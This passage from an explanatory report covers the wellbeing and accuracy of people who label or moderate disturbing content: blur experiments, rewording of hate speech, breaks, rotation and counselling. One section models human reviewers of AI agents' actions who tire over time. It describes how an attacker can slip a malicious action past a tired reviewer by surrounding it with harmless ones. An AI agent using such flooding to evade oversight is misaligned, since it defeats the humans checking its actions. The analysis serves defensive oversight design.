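Their own two experiments found no benefit from greyscale or blur. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 crowd workers to see greyscale, blurred or normal versions of 32 images, most of them disturbing. In the second, 365 workers chose the format themselves, and picked blur only 14% of the time and greyscale 16%. The workers rated their mood and anxiety before and after, and recorded any images that came back to mind uninvited. Neither format reduced these effects, even when workers had chosen it.

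Lewitzka and Takarangi suggest that people may imagine the missing details, which could be as upsetting as seeing them. Their blur was fixed, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about the slider. The first experiment had a good chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect but could have missed a smaller one, which might still add up over thousands of images. The researchers chose images that people could recognise in every format and excluded workers who made too many mistakes, so the experiment didn't test accuracy.

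Letting people adjust the blur on disturbing images costs little and doesn't seem to make them less accurate. But there is little evidence that it protects them, so it is a poor substitute for showing them fewer of these images.

### Softening text

Text is harder to soften because the harm lies in its meaning, and a blurred sentence is unreadable. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers the name of the group that a hateful comment attacks and uses a language model to replace insults with milder wording. In the full version, the moderator can click to see the original.

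Eighty people moderated 100 comments for an invented news site. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets covered, one saw reworded versions, and one saw reworded versions with the option to reveal the originals. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. The two groups that saw reworded comments caught slightly more of the hate speech.

The software did not reduce fatigue or negative emotions. But in interviews, people called it a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the original material, and some felt it kept them from getting used to hateful opinions. A single session may be too short to measure whether it prevents people from getting used to them.

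People who used the software also rated the comments as less severe. This hardly matters for deciding whether a comment breaks a rule, since accuracy stayed about the same. But if a developer trains a model on severity scores, softened text could lead the model to underrate abuse. Rewording is also risky for chatbot output, where the danger may lie in a detail such as the quantity of a chemical. The option to reveal the original helps only if the rater suspects that something is missing.

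Park and colleagues also review tools that highlight offensive words or explain which rule a post may break. These tools can speed up moderation and so shorten exposure to each item. But the explanations give moderators both the AI's verdict and its reasoning, a combination that caused over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If people judge less well as they get tired, asking them to check more can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for AI agents that run commands on a computer. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer judges an action correctly depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

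reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

In an invented example, ten of 100 actions are dangerous. If the reviewer checks all 100 in random order, average reliability is 55.6%, so 4.4 dangerous actions get through on average. If the guard instead sends the reviewer only the 40 riskiest-looking actions, and these include nine of the ten dangerous ones, average reliability is 94%. The guard then misses one dangerous action and the reviewer misses an average of about 0.5, for a total of about 1.5.

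| Actions the reviewer checks | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| All 100, in random order | 4.4 |
| The 40 that look riskiest | 1.5 |
| 40 chosen at random | 6.2 |
| The 40 that look riskiest, then the other 60 | 1.2 |

Reviewing fewer actions is therefore safer only if the guard selects enough of the dangerous ones. In this example, the 40 actions it selects must include at least six of the ten. The last row also shows that extra reviews do no harm when they come at the end, because the harm comes from dangerous actions that reach the reviewer after a long series of harmless ones. However, the last 60 reviews prevent only 0.3 dangerous actions, and an agent that needs permission can't always wait for its actions to be sorted.

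Turan's simulation used 125 proposed actions, mostly chosen because they were hard to judge. With a review capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of them for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when everything was sent. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval, but when it sent only 26%, the attack never worked until the attacker used about 100.

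No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it. If reliability in the invented example fell by less than about 0.4 points per review, rather than the assumed two, checking everything in random order would be safer than checking only the riskiest 40. The model also leaves out recovery, so it can't show how much a break would help. And it treats every review as equally tiring, although a guard that chooses well leaves people with the harder and perhaps more upsetting items.

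### What protection costs

Ten minutes of paid rest in every hour would raise the pay per label in the original costing from $0.75 to $0.90. By the information formula, the breaks would pay for themselves if they raised accuracy from 75% to just over 77%. That seems plausible, but none of these experiments compared raters with and without breaks.

Showing people pleasant pictures or videos during breaks has had mixed results. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook and Cai (2022) had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts and showed some of the moderators pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks. The pictures mostly failed to help. In another experiment, which Park and colleagues describe, pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people labelling videos of car accidents. Such pictures and videos cost almost nothing, so they may be worth trying, but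 they are weak protection for people who read abuse every day.

Cook and Cai also found that people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative experiences. Those who suffer most may quit, so comparing people still in the job could understate the harm. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) cites research suggesting that longer or more frequent exposure to graphic images makes trauma more likely. These findings support limiting exposure, but they don't establish how many hours are safe.

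Limiting each rater to half a day of disturbing material doubles the number of raters needed but doesn't change the total hours of labelling. The developer has to train the extra people and find other work for everyone's remaining hours. If harm is proportional to exposure, the limit only spreads the same total harm over more people. It reduces the total if later hours in the day do more damage than earlier ones.

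Rotating reviewers has a clearer benefit in Turan's model. Four fresh reviewers who each check 25 of the 100 actions would catch all ten dangerous ones, without doing more reviews in total than one tired person would. But this result follows from the same assumed curve, and rotation requires four available trained people.

In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated a system that assigns tasks to raters based on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. This led to fewer labelling errors than using past accuracy alone. However, Mortágua programmed the simulated raters to become less accurate when tired and gave the system their fatigue levels. With real raters, the developer would have to monitor fatigue or rely on raters to report it, and they have good reason not to report it if doing so loses them paid work.

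Counselling is a common form of support, but the evidence on it here comes from accounts rather than trials. Sama's workers were entitled to counselling, but all four interviewed by Perrigo said that sessions were unhelpful and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time. Das and colleagues mention a site in Texas where five counsellors supported about 450 moderators. If each counsellor held 30 individual sessions a week, a moderator could have one every three weeks.

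An hour of counselling a week would take up about 2% of a schedule of five nine-hour shifts, which quotas could easily allow for. At the rate OpenAI paid Sama, that hour would cost $12.50 in labelling time per worker, plus the counsellor's fee. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers refuse any task without penalty.

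Taking people off disturbing work can also cost them money. The most junior workers at Sama earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. When Sama ended the project eight months early, most of the workers moved to other tasks without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that the work had been "a way to provide for our families". If a rotation scheme stopped the bonus whenever someone switched to milder material, workers would have a reason to stay on the worst of it. An employer who wants them to rotate would therefore have to keep paying the bonus.
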